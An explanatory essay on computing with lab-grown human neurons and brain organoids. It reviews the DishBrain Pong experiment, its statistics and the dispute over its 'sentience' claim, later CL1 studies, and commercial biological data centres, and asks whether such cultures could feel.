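# Organoid and cultured-neuron computing and the question of engineered sentience

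## Cultured neurons, brain organoids and two meanings of sentience

A neural culture is a population of neurons that researchers keep alive in a dish or on a chip. Many laboratories use these cultures to study disease or test drugs. A few research groups and companies use them to compute, by sending electrical signals into the neurons, recording which ones fire afterwards, and treating that firing as the output of a machine. Cortical Labs, a company in Melbourne, sells the CL1, a computer containing living human neurons. Organoid intelligence, a programme centred on Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore, aims to build larger computers from three-dimensional pieces of lab-grown human brain tissue. The idea of controlling a simple robot with cultured brain cells is more than 20 years old, according to the review *Emerging brain organoids*, though the early work relied almost entirely on rodent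 neurons.

In animals, the capacity to feel pleasure or pain depends on the nervous system. Companies now sell neural cultures as computers, which raises the question of whether the cultures could come to feel anything before anyone can test for it or regulate it. Kagan, Mahlis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a nomenclature consensus for diverse intelligent systems*, accept that nobody has developed a robust measure of subjective experience. This admission carries some weight because the group includes employees of Cortical Labs and members of the Johns Hopkins centre behind organoid intelligence. Without such a measure, people who disagree about the cultures have to argue from what the tissue is made of, how it connects to the world and what it does.

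### From a donor's cell to a neuron

The human neurons in these systems are usually grown from blood or skin cells donated by consenting adults. A laboratory switches on a handful of genes that are normally active in the early embryo, which turns the donated cells into induced pluripotent stem cells (iPSCs). These can multiply in culture and develop into almost any cell type in the body, including neurons.

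*Harnessing Intelligence from Brain Cells In Vitro* (Kagan, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2025), a review whose authors mostly work at Cortical Labs, explains why the field moved to neurons grown from human stem cells. Taking neurons directly from rodent embryos means killing animals, the cultures typically last weeks and at best months, and rodent neurons do not behave quite like human ones. A stem cell line from one donation can supply many cultures.

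Two methods turn the stem cells into neurons. The slower one imitates embryonic development. Technicians add chemicals that block specific signalling pathways, and the cells become neural stem cells that arrange themselves into rosettes, a flat counterpart of the neural tube from which the brain and spinal cord grow. Growth factors then steer the cells towards a particular region, such as cortex or midbrain, depending on dose and timing. The product is a mixture of neurons and glia, the non-neuronal cells that support them. The faster method makes the stem cells overproduce a protein, very often neurogenin 2 (NGN2), that commits them to becoming neurons. It often skips the intermediate stages.

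Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022) used both methods in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, the paper that introduced the Pong-playing system DishBrain. Their NGN2 cells typically showed electrical activity between days 14 and 24, while cells from the slower method did not fire in synchronised bursts until day 73.

However, the fast method can yield an almost pure population of one cell type. In a 2025 review, Kagan and colleagues warn that this may not reproduce the dynamics that arise when several types interact. They propose a search for "a minimal viable brain", the smallest set of neuron types that gives rise to a given information-processing ability. Two products that both contain "human neurons" can therefore hold quite different tissue, and an argument about whether one of them could feel may not apply to the other.

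### Flat layers, organoids and assembloids

The simplest culture is a flat layer, or monolayer. Technicians spread neurons over the surface of a chip, where the cells settle, send out branches and connect. Some groups leave the arrangement to chance, while others pattern it with sticky molecules on the surface or silicone channels that confine the growing branches. DishBrain used unpatterned layers, with roughly a million cells on each chip according to *Playing Brains*, an ethical analysis of the experiment. Its makers kept some human cultures on the chip for more than three months. Such a layer contains cortical neurons but has almost none of the anatomical structure of a cortex.

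A neural organoid has some anatomy. *A nomenclature consensus for nervous system organoids and assembloids* (Paşca, Arlotta and colleagues, 2022) defines organoids as laboratory-grown cellular systems that emerge by self-organisation, include several cell types, and show some of the structure and function of an organ or part of one. Self-organisation is essential, so a ball of fully formed neurons packed together does not count if the cells barely rearrange themselves afterwards. Researchers can use chemical signals to guide an organoid to resemble one region, such as the retina or the cerebral cortex. If they leave it unguided, it develops a less predictable mixture of tissue from several regions.

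*Organoid intelligence (OI)* (Smirnova, Caffo and colleagues, 2023), the paper that set out the Johns Hopkins programme, describes organoids less than half a millimetre across with fewer than 100,000 cells each. That is a tenth of the number on a DishBrain chip, so a three-dimensional culture does not necessarily have more cells than a flat one. Other groups have grown organoids three to five millimetres wide and kept them for more than a year. The programme's early target is about 10 million cells per organoid, which would be less than one eight-thousandth of the number of neurons in a human brain.

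An assembloid joins organoids together, or joins an organoid to another specialised cell type, so that the parts integrate. Researchers might fuse cortex with thalamus, for instance, or add immune cells or the cells that line blood vessels. *Recreating the human brain* explains that they do this because single organoids lack a reproducible spatial layout and reveal little about how brain regions interact. Assembloids help, but Wang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Brain Organoids*, judge that they mainly approximate early development and do not match the complexity or precision of circuits in a living brain.

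Pașca, Arlotta and colleagues (2025), in *A framework for neural organoids, assembloids and transplantation studies*, list three constraints on organoids and assembloids: they have no working blood vessels, their neurons and glia do not fully mature, and they receive none of the meaningful sensory input that shapes a developing brain. Without vessels, oxygen and nutrients have to seep in from the surface and cells in the core tend to die, which limits how large the tissue can grow. Devices that pump fluid past the tissue reduce the problem, but Wang and colleagues (2026) still count fully developed vessels among the unsolved challenges.

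The range of cell types is also narrow. Astrocytes, a major class of glia, often take four to five months to appear in a cortical organoid. In 2023, Smirnova and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet reported brain organoids with natural levels of glia, though their own preliminary work looked promising.

Accounts of the layering differ. Smirnova and colleagues point to organoids with layered patterns, insulating myelin sheaths on about 40 per cent of their axons (compared with about 50 per cent in the human brain), and electrical waves that one group compared to the EEGs of preterm babies. Pașca and colleagues caution that researchers often struggle to make out multiple cortical layers, and that the more mature features of brain anatomy are generally absent. Both accounts can be true of tissue that begins to organise itself like a cortex and then stalls. The waves resemble a preterm baby's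 EEG only as recordings, and the organoid producing them has no brainstem, senses or body.

The age of the tissue also matters. Pașca and colleagues note that human neurons in culture develop largely on their natural timetable, which spans hundreds of days before birth and decades after it. A culture that dies at three months therefore never reaches the later stages. Better life support, which sellers of living computers have commercial reasons to want, would also give the tissue more time to mature.

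### How a chip writes to neurons and reads from them

When a neuron fires, charged particles flow across its membrane and slightly change the voltage just outside the cell. A multielectrode array is a chip with a grid of electrodes that can detect these changes, which is how engineers "read" from a culture. They "write" to it by sending a small electrical pulse through an electrode, which makes nearby neurons more likely to fire.

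The pulses have only the meaning that experimenters assign them. Software might represent an object's position by which electrode it stimulates, and its distance by how rapidly it sends the pulses. A decoder then counts the firing in chosen patches of the chip and converts the counts into an action, such as moving a cursor up or down. Papers in the field use the terms "sensory" and "motor" regions, but in a flat culture these are patches of electrodes that the experimenters have picked, and the cells above them are not sensory or motor tissue in the way that parts of a brain are.

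High-density arrays can place several electrodes beneath a single cell and follow a signal along its axon, but they produce so much data that it is hard to process in real time. Low-density arrays give only a general picture of activity around each electrode, although they can typically stimulate at more points. Both kinds mostly reach the cells that touch the surface, which is tolerable for a flat layer but a serious limitation for an organoid, whose interior goes largely unrecorded. Long contact with a flat chip can also introduce artefacts into the recordings. Engineers are trying needles, flexible shells and stretchable meshes, and Pașca and colleagues call for devices that could record from intact organoids for hundreds of days. Until such devices exist, researchers looking for signs of experience in an organoid will have only a partial record of its activity.

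Systems also differ in whether the recorded activity affects what the culture receives next. In an open loop, researchers stimulate the culture and record its response, but the response does not change later stimulation. Reservoir computing works this way. The living network transforms an input signal into a richer pattern of activity, and researchers train a simple statistical model to classify the pattern. Such systems have performed various classification tasks, but all the learning takes place in the external model. Kagan and colleagues state in their 2025 review that the neurons do not learn to associate an input with a desired response.

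In a closed loop, the culture's activity changes the stimulation it receives next, much as an animal's view shifts when it turns its head. If the neurons in one patch fire and the cursor moves, the next pulses reflect the new position. Any change of input that depends on the output is enough to close the loop, so this requirement is easy to meet. The DishBrain paper by Kagan and colleagues describes this feedback as a form of "embodiment". Theories of consciousness disagree about whether a simulated game can stand in for a body.

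A closed loop makes learning in the tissue possible, but if the decoder adapts during the session, a better score could come from the software rather than the tissue.

### Feeling and responsiveness

The title of the DishBrain paper says that neurons in a dish "exhibit sentience". In the paper, Kagan and colleagues defined the word in a narrow technical sense, as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. Many readers took it to mean something else. Many scientists reacted negatively, and thirty researchers set out to explain why in *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), a reply in the same journal.

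*Future challenges for UK regulation of brain organoid research* notes that some writers apply "sentience" to anything that reacts to stimuli, which would include plants, while others reserve it for beings that have good and bad experiences and whose lives matter to them. Below, "responsiveness" refers to the first property and "sentience" to the second, the capacity to have felt experiences, especially pleasant or unpleasant ones.

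A retinal organoid illustrates the difference between responsiveness and experience. Its cells respond to light and carry out some of the steps by which a real retina converts light into electrical signals, but Paşca and colleagues advise scientists not to suggest that it has vision or sight. Instruments can confirm that the organoid responds to light, but this measurement gives no evidence about whether it experiences brightness. The same is true of measurements showing that a neuron culture adjusts its firing after feedback.

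Consciousness is the broader notion of having any subjective experience at all, even a neutral one. Valence is the pleasant or unpleasant quality that an experience may have, and it makes a sensation good or bad for the one who has it. A being has moral status if it matters for its own sake, so that others owe it some consideration. People can still have duties concerning a culture without moral status, but they owe those duties to someone else, such as a donor who consented to one use of the cells and not another.

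Gaillard, Pence and Botbol‐Baum (2025) argue in *Organoid Ethical Typology* that a complex neural organoid that became sentient or conscious would qualify for a certain moral status, even as a research object. They say scientists ought to treat potentially sentient organoids on a par with other sentient entities in the laboratory, such as animals. They add that neural organoids are still very crude compared with any mammal's brain, so some of these questions are anticipatory. Their argument does not settle where the threshold lies, and people disagree about where it is and what to do while nobody can locate it.

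Smirnova and colleagues favour developing organoid intelligence with ethicists and members of the public involved as the research proceeds. They call this approach embedded ethics. Sceptics hold that existing cultures feel nothing, because the tissue lacks the organisation and the connection to a body and a world that feeling requires. Advocates of precaution reply that developers should accept safeguards now, because many cultures may already be in use by the time anyone can prove that one suffers.

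## How DishBrain played Pong and what the experiment showed

Kagan and colleagues based their claim of sentience on a simplified version of Pong, the 1970s arcade game in which players move a paddle up and down to return a bouncing ball. Their version has one paddle with a wall opposite it. According to Scientific American's coverage of the results, the cells respond to electrical signals from the electrodes rather than images on a screen, and the researchers converted those signals and the cells' responses into a picture of the game for human viewers.

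### One rally, step by step

The chip under the cells has about 26,000 electrodes in eight square millimetres, and the system can record from 1,024 of them at a time. Kagan and colleagues set aside 626 recording electrodes as a "sensory" area and placed eight stimulating electrodes within it. They divided the remaining recording electrodes into four patches and assigned each to one of two "motor" regions.

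A rally begins when the simulated ball sets off in a random direction. The software selects which of the eight electrodes to pulse based on the ball's position relative to the paddle. It pulses that electrode 4 times a second when the ball is at the far wall, rising steadily to 40 times a second as the ball nears the paddle. The researchers set each pulse at 75 millivolts to avoid forcing cells to fire while they were in a state that resists firing.

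Every 10 milliseconds the software counts the spikes (individual firings) in each of the two motor regions. The paddle moves up if one region is more active and down if the other is. The software then updates the ball's position, and the next pulses reflect the new position. About 5 milliseconds pass between a spike and the resulting stimulation.

If the paddle hits the ball, all eight electrodes pulse together at 100 Hz for 100 milliseconds. This burst is the same every time. The ball bounces and the rally continues. If the paddle misses, the rally ends and the software delivers 150-millivolt pulses at 5 Hz for four seconds, at random times on random electrodes. Kagan and colleagues expected this higher voltage to make cells fire regardless of their state. After a short pause, a new ball appears.

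The decoder had no weights that adjusted to success or failure during play, so the software could not have learned the game in place of the cells. It did scale the activity of each motor region towards a common target of 20 Hz, because a culture with lopsided firing would otherwise drive the paddle to one side.

A subtler risk is that electrodes pick up the stimulation pulses as well as the neurons' activity. If the software counts a pulse as a spike, the ball signal can steer the paddle even when the cells contribute nothing. Kagan and colleagues suspected this was happening after chips without cells appeared to perform during pilot testing. Their first filter did not work, so they replaced it with one that ignores all motor readings whenever the software sends a pulse. They also chose a layout of motor patches that avoids a direct path from input to output.

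The NESS (2022), a sceptical science blog, objected that Pong was only a metaphor for what was happening, since a programmer could have drawn the same inputs and outputs in hundreds of other ways. This seems correct, but the claim of learning depends on whether the culture's firing came to track the ball signal well enough to raise the number of hits, not on how the signals were drawn.

### Why unpredictable input should drive learning

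Trainers can reward animals with food, but a culture has no appetite, so the researchers needed another way to make hits and misses affect it differently. They took one from the free energy principle, a theory of self-organising systems developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, a co-author of the DishBrain paper.

The theory begins with "surprise", a number that measures how improbable an input is according to a system's model of its surroundings. The term does not refer to a feeling. If the model gives an input o the probability p(o), the surprise is −log p(o). For example, if the model treats a pulse as equally likely to arrive at any of eight electrodes, the pulse's location carries 3 bits of surprise, because log₂ 8 = 3. A burst that always arrives at all eight electrodes carries no surprise about location once the model has come to expect it.

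Surprise is usually too hard to calculate directly, because the calculation has to cover every hidden cause that might have produced the input. The theory therefore uses a more tractable quantity called variational free energy:

F = −log p(o) + D

D is the mismatch between the system's current estimate of the hidden causes and the best estimate it could make from the input. D is never negative, so F is at least as large as the surprise. A system that keeps F low therefore keeps surprise low.

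The system can lower F either by improving its estimate, which shrinks D, or by acting on the world so that it receives inputs its model predicts. Someone who feels an unexpected draught can work out that a window is open, or can get up and close it. Friston calls the account that covers both perception and action "active inference". The claim is that the activity of the network in the dish changes as though it were minimising F, not that the neurons carry out this algebra.

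In DishBrain, a miss leads to four seconds of noise and a hit leads to a regular burst. If the principle applies to the culture, its activity should drift, even without a reward, towards patterns that produce hits, because those patterns make its input more predictable.

Kagan and colleagues also describe a more ordinary mechanism that leads to the same prediction. A rapid, regular burst may strengthen the connections that were active during a hit, while random stimulation may disrupt those that were active before a miss. We therefore cannot tell from improved play which account is right. Besides being less predictable, the stimulation after a miss has twice the voltage of the stimulation after a hit and lasts forty times as long.

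To test the free energy principle more directly, the researchers measured the information entropy (average surprise) of the cells' firing. They predicted that entropy would fall during play and rise after the random stimulation. Entropy was indeed lower during play than at rest, and it rose after a miss (t = 4.89, p = 2.0 × 10⁻⁶), with no change at the corresponding moments during rest (p = 0.987). The free energy principle implies these results, but random pulses would probably make firing less orderly under almost any theory of how neurons work.

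### The main comparison

Kagan and colleagues analysed 399 sessions of 20 minutes each, comparing the first 5 minutes with the remaining 15. Their main score was average rally length, the number of hits per miss. Two groups of neurons played the game, and three groups served as controls.

| Group | What moved the paddle | Sessions | Change in average rally length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human neurons | 11 cultures receiving the ball signal | 138 | Longer (t = 10.44, p = 3.92 × 10⁻¹⁹) |
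| Mouse neurons | 9 cultures receiving the ball signal | 101 | Longer (t = 6.15, p = 5.27 × 10⁻⁸) |
| Rest | 20 cultures receiving no stimulation | 42 | No significant increase |
| No cells | 6 chips containing only nutrient fluid | 80 | No significant increase |
| Software | Random noise in a simulation | 38 | No significant increase |

The t value compares the average change with how much the change varied between sessions. The p value is the probability of seeing a result at least that extreme if nothing had really changed. Neither measures how many extra hits the cultures made, and the paper reports effect sizes only in its supplementary tables. A very small p value can accompany a small effect. In another analysis, Kagan and colleagues found that the correlation between the two motor regions fell over the first five minutes of play (p = 1.72 × 10⁻⁷), but time explained only 1.3 per cent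 of the variation in that correlation (R² = 0.013).

In the first 5 minutes, the human cultures scored worse than the mouse cultures, the chips without cells and the software playing at random. Kagan and colleagues suggest that the cells may have been controlling the paddle in a maladaptive way at first, or exploring. Some of the human cultures' large improvement was therefore a recovery from a score below chance. The comparison between groups in the later 15 minutes is better evidence than that improvement. By then both the human and mouse cultures had longer average rallies than all three control groups, and the human cultures were slightly ahead of the mouse cultures.

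Two other measures also improved over time. Both mouse and human cell cultures had fewer "aces", where the paddle misses the ball without a single hit (p = 0.008 for mouse cells and 2.13 × 10⁻⁸ for human cells), and more long rallies of over three hits.

The comparison with controls is less clear for long rallies, because the text and a figure caption differ. In the text, Kagan and colleagues write that mouse cultures had significantly more long rallies than all three control groups in the later period, while human cultures had significantly more than only the software group. In the caption, they write that human cultures beat all three. The caption names the human group in two consecutive sentences, so the second may have been meant to name the mouse group. If the text is right, the human cultures did not have significantly more long rallies than chips without cells.

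Some simpler explanations fit the data poorly. The researchers considered whether stimulation just made the paddle move more and so hit the ball more often, but the software group moved the paddle most and did no better than the other controls. Paddle movement also did not correlate significantly with rally length. Human kidney cells, which do not fire, showed no improvement either. Uneven tissue did limit performance, and cultures apparently could not beat the controls at all when activity in the two motor regions was too lopsided.

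My main reservation would normally be about the number of independent cultures, and here it applies with some force.

The 138 sessions with human cells came from only 11 cultures, and repeated sessions with one culture are not independent tests. A p value of 3.92 × 10⁻¹⁹ therefore reflects the number of sessions more than the number of cultures. Kagan and colleagues did not use a statistical method to set the sample size in advance, randomise the experiments or blind the investigators to the condition during testing. They argue that experimenter bias could not influence such a controlled set-up, and they blinded the conditions where possible before the final analysis.

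### What happened when the feedback changed

If feedback drives learning, removing it should stop the improvement. Kagan and colleagues tested this in 486 further sessions, with three sessions a day over three days. They scored each culture relative to its own performance at rest.

In the "stimulus" condition, cultures received the usual burst after a hit and noise after a miss. In the "silent" condition, they received neither. After a miss, the software stopped all stimulation for a matching period, then restarted the ball in a random direction. In the "no feedback" condition, a missed ball bounced off the wall behind the paddle and play continued. These cultures still received the signal showing where the ball was.

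Average rally length increased significantly over a session only in the stimulus condition (t = 7.48, p = 1.58 × 10⁻¹²). In the later minutes, the stimulus condition also outperformed the other two, and the silent condition outperformed no feedback by a smaller margin. Information about the ball was therefore not enough to improve play.

The result from the silent condition fits the free energy principle up to a point. A miss still made the future less predictable, because the ball restarted in a random direction, but less so than four seconds of noise would. The measurements inside the culture fit less well, because silence after a miss raised the entropy of the cells' firing more than random stimulation did but produced less learning. Kagan and colleagues call their findings on entropy supportive but not conclusive.

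The experiment also doesn't show which part of the feedback caused the improvement, because the silent condition removed both the burst after a hit and the noise after a miss. A useful control would give cultures the same stimulation at times unrelated to their play. If they still improved, the stimulation itself would be responsible, rather than its link to hits and misses. Kagan and colleagues list stimulation decoupled from the game among the experiments still to do, along with longer delays between the cells' activity and its effect.

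Cultures improved within a session but appeared to start again in the next one, and no gain built up across the three days. The researchers say this is unsurprising for cortical cells, which are not specialised for long-term memory. So "learned to play Pong" describes a change lasting minutes, and the experiment gives no good evidence of a lasting skill.

### The dispute over the title

The DishBrain paper defined sentience narrowly, as being "responsive to sensory impressions", but it still provoked an argument. Balci and colleagues wrote that the paper had set off a wave of positive media coverage and a widespread negative reaction among scientists, and they defended that reaction as legitimate. They objected to the paper's central claim that a single layer of neurons could display "intelligent and sentient behavior". The thirty signatories of their response work at institutions including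 the Allen Institute for Neural Dynamics, Harvard Medical School and Johns Hopkins University.

In *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied to charges that they had oversold the work, used terms without support and left out earlier research. They said their intention had been "deflationary". Writers on the free energy principle routinely give everyday words technical meanings, so that a "belief" is a probability distribution and "sentient behavior" is active inference. Kagan and colleagues argued that using "sentience" this way reduces it to something researchers can test. They also said they had added a clear definition to the peer-reviewed version after comments on an earlier preprint.

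This explains what they meant, but it is a weak defence of the title. Someone who reads only the headline doesn't see the definition, and the ordinary meaning of the word is much more exciting than the technical one. The two meanings are also close. For the free energy account, the reply cites a work called *Sentience and the Origins of Consciousness*, and Kagan and colleagues say that their approach supports collaborations to test theories of consciousness. Readers who assumed that the paper had something to do with feeling made an understandable mistake.

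They also defended the paper's reception, reporting that sentiment analysis classed fewer than 9 per cent of responses as negative. That figure does not address the point made by Balci and colleagues, who had distinguished the media's enthusiasm from scientists' reaction.

Kagan and colleagues conceded that their introduction had omitted the earlier research their critics pointed to, and they blamed space limits. In a Science in Public press release, *Human brain cells in a dish learn to play Pong*, Hon Weng Chong of Cortical Labs had called the field "brand new, virgin territory". Yet the DishBrain paper cites a 2008 article by Bakkum, Chao and Potter on an "embodied cortical network in a goal-directed learning task". DishBrain improved on such work by using human cells and more extensive controls, but the basic idea of training a culture through a closed loop was already well over a decade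 old.

Kagan is an employee of Cortical Labs. He and Andy Kitchen own shares in the company and have an interest in related patents, and two other authors received funding from it. The two writers of the critical letter declared no competing interests, and the other signatories were not asked. The commercial interests are a reason to want independent tests, though they do not make the data wrong.

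The exchange ended with some agreement. Kagan and colleagues accepted that misunderstandings should not drive the ethical debate, and proposed that papers include glossaries until the field settles on standard terms. Glossaries would help with the confusion over words but would not settle whether the cultures feel anything, which the experiment did not try to measure.

### Later tests of the learning claim

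In 2022 and 2025, researchers linked to Cortical Labs published comparisons of neuron cultures with deep reinforcement learning, which trains an artificial neural network by trial and error and often needs a great deal of practice. They compared sample efficiency, meaning how much each system learns from a given amount of practice.

*Embodied Neurocomputation* (Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2026) reports a later and much larger experiment, which ran 26 cultures on CL1 machines for about 4,000 hours in total. The cultures had to steer a simulated agent around a six-by-six grid to find food. At each step, the culture received one of three signals, showing whether the food's "odour" was strongest ahead, to the left, or either to the right or behind. The software compared activity in three regions of the chip with their recent baselines, and the most active region determined whether the agent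 moved forward, turned left or turned right.

The feedback resembled DishBrain's. A rewarded step led to regular bursts at 100 Hz, and any other step led to random stimulation. The encoding, decoding and feedback rules stayed fixed during each trial, so the software did not adapt here either.

Zhou and colleagues first tried 1,296 combinations of pulse strength, pulse width, frequency and game speed, then narrowed these to 64 and finally to 12 that consistently beat the baselines. With the best settings, cultures scored 3.6 times as much as a replay of spontaneous neural activity in a single run of 150 steps, and 5.6 times as much when the steps were split into five episodes with two-minute rests. The cultures also beat a deep Q-network, a standard reinforcement learning program, by factors of 1.18 and 1.25 after the same number of steps.

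Unlike the p values from DishBrain, these ratios indicate the size of the effect. But 150 steps is very little practice for a deep Q-network, and the task is easy. A programmer could write a good player in three lines that moves forward if the food is ahead, turns left if it is to the left, and otherwise turns right. Zhou and colleagues deliberately left out rule-based and simple tabular methods because, they argued, these do not capture complex learning dynamics. The result therefore suggests that cultures can adapt quickly on a simple task, but it does not show that they learn better than software in general.

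Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the cells were responsible. They measured whether the culture's action matched the one indicated by the signal more often in the fifth episode than in the first. The match rate rose for the top 1 per cent of settings and stayed roughly flat for chips without neurons and for a version with the decoder's map scrambled. It fell for the bottom 1 per cent, which they interpret as the cells adapting in a way that did not help with the task.

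The apparent learning could also be an effect of selection. If researchers sort noisy results by score, the best group will tend to show improvement and the worst group decline, even when no learning occurred. The flat controls count against this explanation only if they were selected in the same way. Zhou and colleagues also applied the best settings to different cultures in different sessions and report that the learning appeared again, which is stronger evidence than the controls.

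They are cautious about memory because the rest between trials was as long as the rest between episodes, so effects of earlier stimulation could have carried over. They also avoid the word "memory" because they have not yet formally defined it in their framework. The absence of lasting gains in DishBrain therefore remains unresolved.

The study extends the DishBrain approach to a new task, but it is not an independent replication because all its authors work at Cortical Labs or the Honda Research Institute Europe. Together, the two experiments make it reasonable to believe that flat cultures can change their activity in response to feedback and so improve on simple tasks within minutes. The size and reliability of the effect are less certain.

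### From learning to feeling

If the cultures do learn, their learning is evidence of sentience only to the extent that we would expect it more from a culture that feels than from one that does not. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio P(learning | sentient) / P(learning | not sentient). If the ratio is close to 1, learning should hardly change anyone's opinion about whether a culture is sentient.

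There are good reasons to think it is close to 1. Neurons strengthen and weaken their connections according to their activity, and this can improve performance whether or not the culture experiences anything. The neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones told the Science Media Centre that the DishBrain results were no surprise, because networks in the brain learn and adapt this way. She described the cultures as showing simple circuit responses.

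Systems that few people would consider sentient can also learn. The deep Q-network in the 2026 experiment learned by trial and error on the same grid as the cultures. If a rising score were good evidence that the cultures were sentient, it would be good evidence that the program was too. Neurons may differ from software in a way that matters, but then the argument rests on what the culture is made of, and the learning adds little to it.

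Living tissue provides a closer comparison. Rats whose spinal cords have been cut can learn to hold up a leg to avoid a shock, although the part of the cord that learns has no connection to the brain. Despite this learning, it is doubtful that the isolated cord feels anything.

The vocabulary of the free energy principle can make it seem easier than it is to infer feeling from behaviour. A culture "avoids surprise" when its activity shifts towards states with more predictable input, which does not mean that it dislikes noise. Whether unpredictable stimulation could feel bad to the culture depends on what valence requires, which cannot be determined from Pong scores.

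Learning is stronger evidence of sentience in animals because it comes with other evidence. An injured animal may guard the wound, give up food to avoid further harm, or learn to prefer a place where it received a painkiller. In the DishBrain experiment, the researchers recorded one kind of behaviour, paddle movement, in a game whose goal they had chosen.

The cultures' failure to retain anything from day to day does not show that they feel nothing, since people with severe amnesia can be unable to form lasting memories and still feel pain.

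## Living neural cultures on the market

In 2022, a laboratory repeating the DishBrain experiment would have had to grow the neurons, keep them alive and build the electronics. Cortical Labs now sells the CL1, a self-contained computer with human neurons growing on a chip. Customers can also rent time on the company's machines over the internet, so the person who decides what signals a culture receives may be a programmer on another continent who never sees the cells.

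### What a customer gets

The CL1 went on sale in March 2025, and Tom's Hardware puts its price at about $35,000. According to TechSpot's *That Doom-running, human brain cell-powered computer is headed for data centers*, the box contains life support for the cells, recording equipment and the software that runs the customer's program, and can keep the neurons alive for up to six months. A customer can copy a program from one CL1 to another, but nobody can copy the connections that have formed in a culture, so anything the cells have learned is lost when they die.

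Users of the rental service work in Jupyter notebooks, a common tool for running Python code, through a browser, while Cortical Labs maintains the cells. On its sales page, *Cortical Cloud*, the company invites developers to "deploy code to real neurons, no lab or device required". IT Brief Australia reports that the service, at first limited to in-house researchers and early partners, is now open to the public. Cortical Labs also offers a simulator, so users can test a program on an ordinary computer before running it on neurons.

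A CL1 customer sees much less of the culture than the DishBrain researchers did. DishBrain could record from 1,024 electrodes at once. The CL1 has 64, and customers can use about 60 of them. If a culture has 800,000 neurons, that is about one usable electrode for every 13,000 neurons.

### From a customer's code to the cells and back

A group at Dresden University of Technology rented a CL1 in Melbourne and tried to make its culture recognise handwritten digits (Schottlender, Volkova and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks*). *CL API* (Hogan, Doherty and colleagues, 2026), written by Cortical Labs staff, describes the programming interface the group used. Together, the two papers show what happens between a customer's code and the cells.

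The Dresden program shrank a picture of a 0 or a 1 to a four-by-four grid of pixels, each with its own electrode. In the most successful version, each electrode delivered a short train of pulses, and the brightness of its pixel set the gap between pulses.

A program requests a pulse by specifying the electrodes and the pulse's duration, current and polarity. A typical example in the interface paper is 200 microseconds at −2 microamperes followed by 200 microseconds at +2. The two halves cancel out, which protects the electrode and the cells from a build-up of charge. If the electrode is free, the pulse begins 80 to 120 microseconds after the request. Otherwise the request joins a queue, and the program can make several queues wait for one another so that their next pulses start together.

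The machine samples the voltage at each electrode 25,000 times a second. When it detects a spike, it gives the customer's program the time and the electrode number, and the program can also retrieve the three milliseconds of voltage around the spike. The program can respond within the same 40-microsecond step. If its calculations take too long, it stops with an error by default, because a late response could be mistaken for a change in the cells.

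To turn these spikes into an answer, Schottlender and colleagues first showed the culture digits without feedback and used its responses to train a decoder to tell a 0 from a 1 by where and when the first spikes appeared. They then stopped training the decoder and began giving the culture feedback based on the decoder's answers. A correct answer led to a tenth of a second of pulses at 100 Hz, and a wrong one to four seconds at 5 Hz, a scheme modelled on DishBrain's. A session covered 1,000 digits and took about three hours, followed by three hours of rest. The CL1 can save the spikes, the pulses and the raw voltages in a single file.

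Hogan and colleagues describe the interface as a "contract" that guarantees when pulses start and in what order. They explicitly do not guarantee that the cells will respond the same way each time. This is a large exception for a product sold as a computer, because the same program can give different results on two cultures, or on the same culture on different days.

### What the Dresden group found

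In its best session, the culture's answers were right 95.6 per cent of the time, up from 91.9 per cent before feedback began. I would not read much into the increase, because this was the best of 55 sessions with that way of encoding the picture, all on a single culture. The group tried four other combinations of encoding and decoding, between one and seven times each, and with each of them accuracy fell by 4 to 24 percentage points once feedback began. The decoder was fixed by then, so drift in the cells' responses away from those it was trained on could explain the falls.

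The task was also easy. A 0 is empty in the middle and a 1 is not, so a few lines of ordinary code could separate most of them. The paper reports no comparison with either a cell-free chip or a decoder that reads the 16 pixels directly. With four digits instead of two, accuracy dropped to 50.6 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

Schottlender and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They present the figures as evidence about one culture, and they report that its activity later became concentrated in a small area of the chip, which reduced its accuracy even after they adjusted the electrodes. Cortical Labs tells customers that its neural systems need minimal energy and training data "to master complex tasks". That claim goes far beyond this result, in which a culture learned to tell a 0 from a 1 after thousands of examples.

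The sessions also show how much a customer controls what the cells undergo. The Dresden group call the four-second signal "punishment", a machine-learning term that does not imply the cells feel anything. In a session with 51 per cent accuracy, 490 wrong answers would trigger about 33 minutes of this signal, compared with about three minutes in the best session. If this stimulation could be unpleasant for a culture, badly written code would make its life worse, and a low score would be the only sign the programmer saw.

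### Melbourne, Singapore and the plan for 1,000 units

Cortical Labs announced two "biological data centres" in March 2026. TechSpot reported 120 CL1 units at the Melbourne site. The other site is in Singapore, where the company has partnered with DayOne, which builds and runs conventional data centres. Bloomberg's *Human Brain Cells Run New Data Centers in Singapore, Melbourne* (2026) described both sites as small and the technology as years or decades away from challenging mainstream chips.

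NUS Medicine (2026), the medical school of the National University of Singapore, demonstrated the first Singapore rack to more than 80 guests on 6 August. The rack holds 20 CL1 units, with cells grown at the university's Life Sciences Institute under the neuroscientist Rickie Patani. NUS Medicine describes it as the world's first "independently operated" rack of its kind.

The next step is to move from the university into one of DayOne's commercial buildings. DayOne says the partners are exploring a phased expansion to as many as 1,000 units, subject to technical validation and regulatory approval. The 1,000-unit centre reported in headlines is therefore the upper limit of what they are considering.

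Both NUS Medicine and DayOne say that biological data centres use "brain-like organoids". This is probably a mistake, at least for the current machines, because the CL1's neurons grow as a flat layer across a chip. The distinction matters because people who worry about sentience usually worry more about organoids than about flat cultures.

### How many neurons?

Published neuron counts for the CL1 differ by a factor of four. TechSpot, Tom's Hardware and Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* all give about 200,000. Schottlender and colleagues give about 800,000 for the machines they rented. IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) gives 16 million for the Singapore rack, or 800,000 per unit.

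| Installation | At 200,000 a unit | At 800,000 a unit |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore rack, 20 units | 4 million | 16 million |
| Melbourne, 120 units | 24 million | 96 million |
| Possible Singapore expansion, 1,000 units | 200 million | 800 million |

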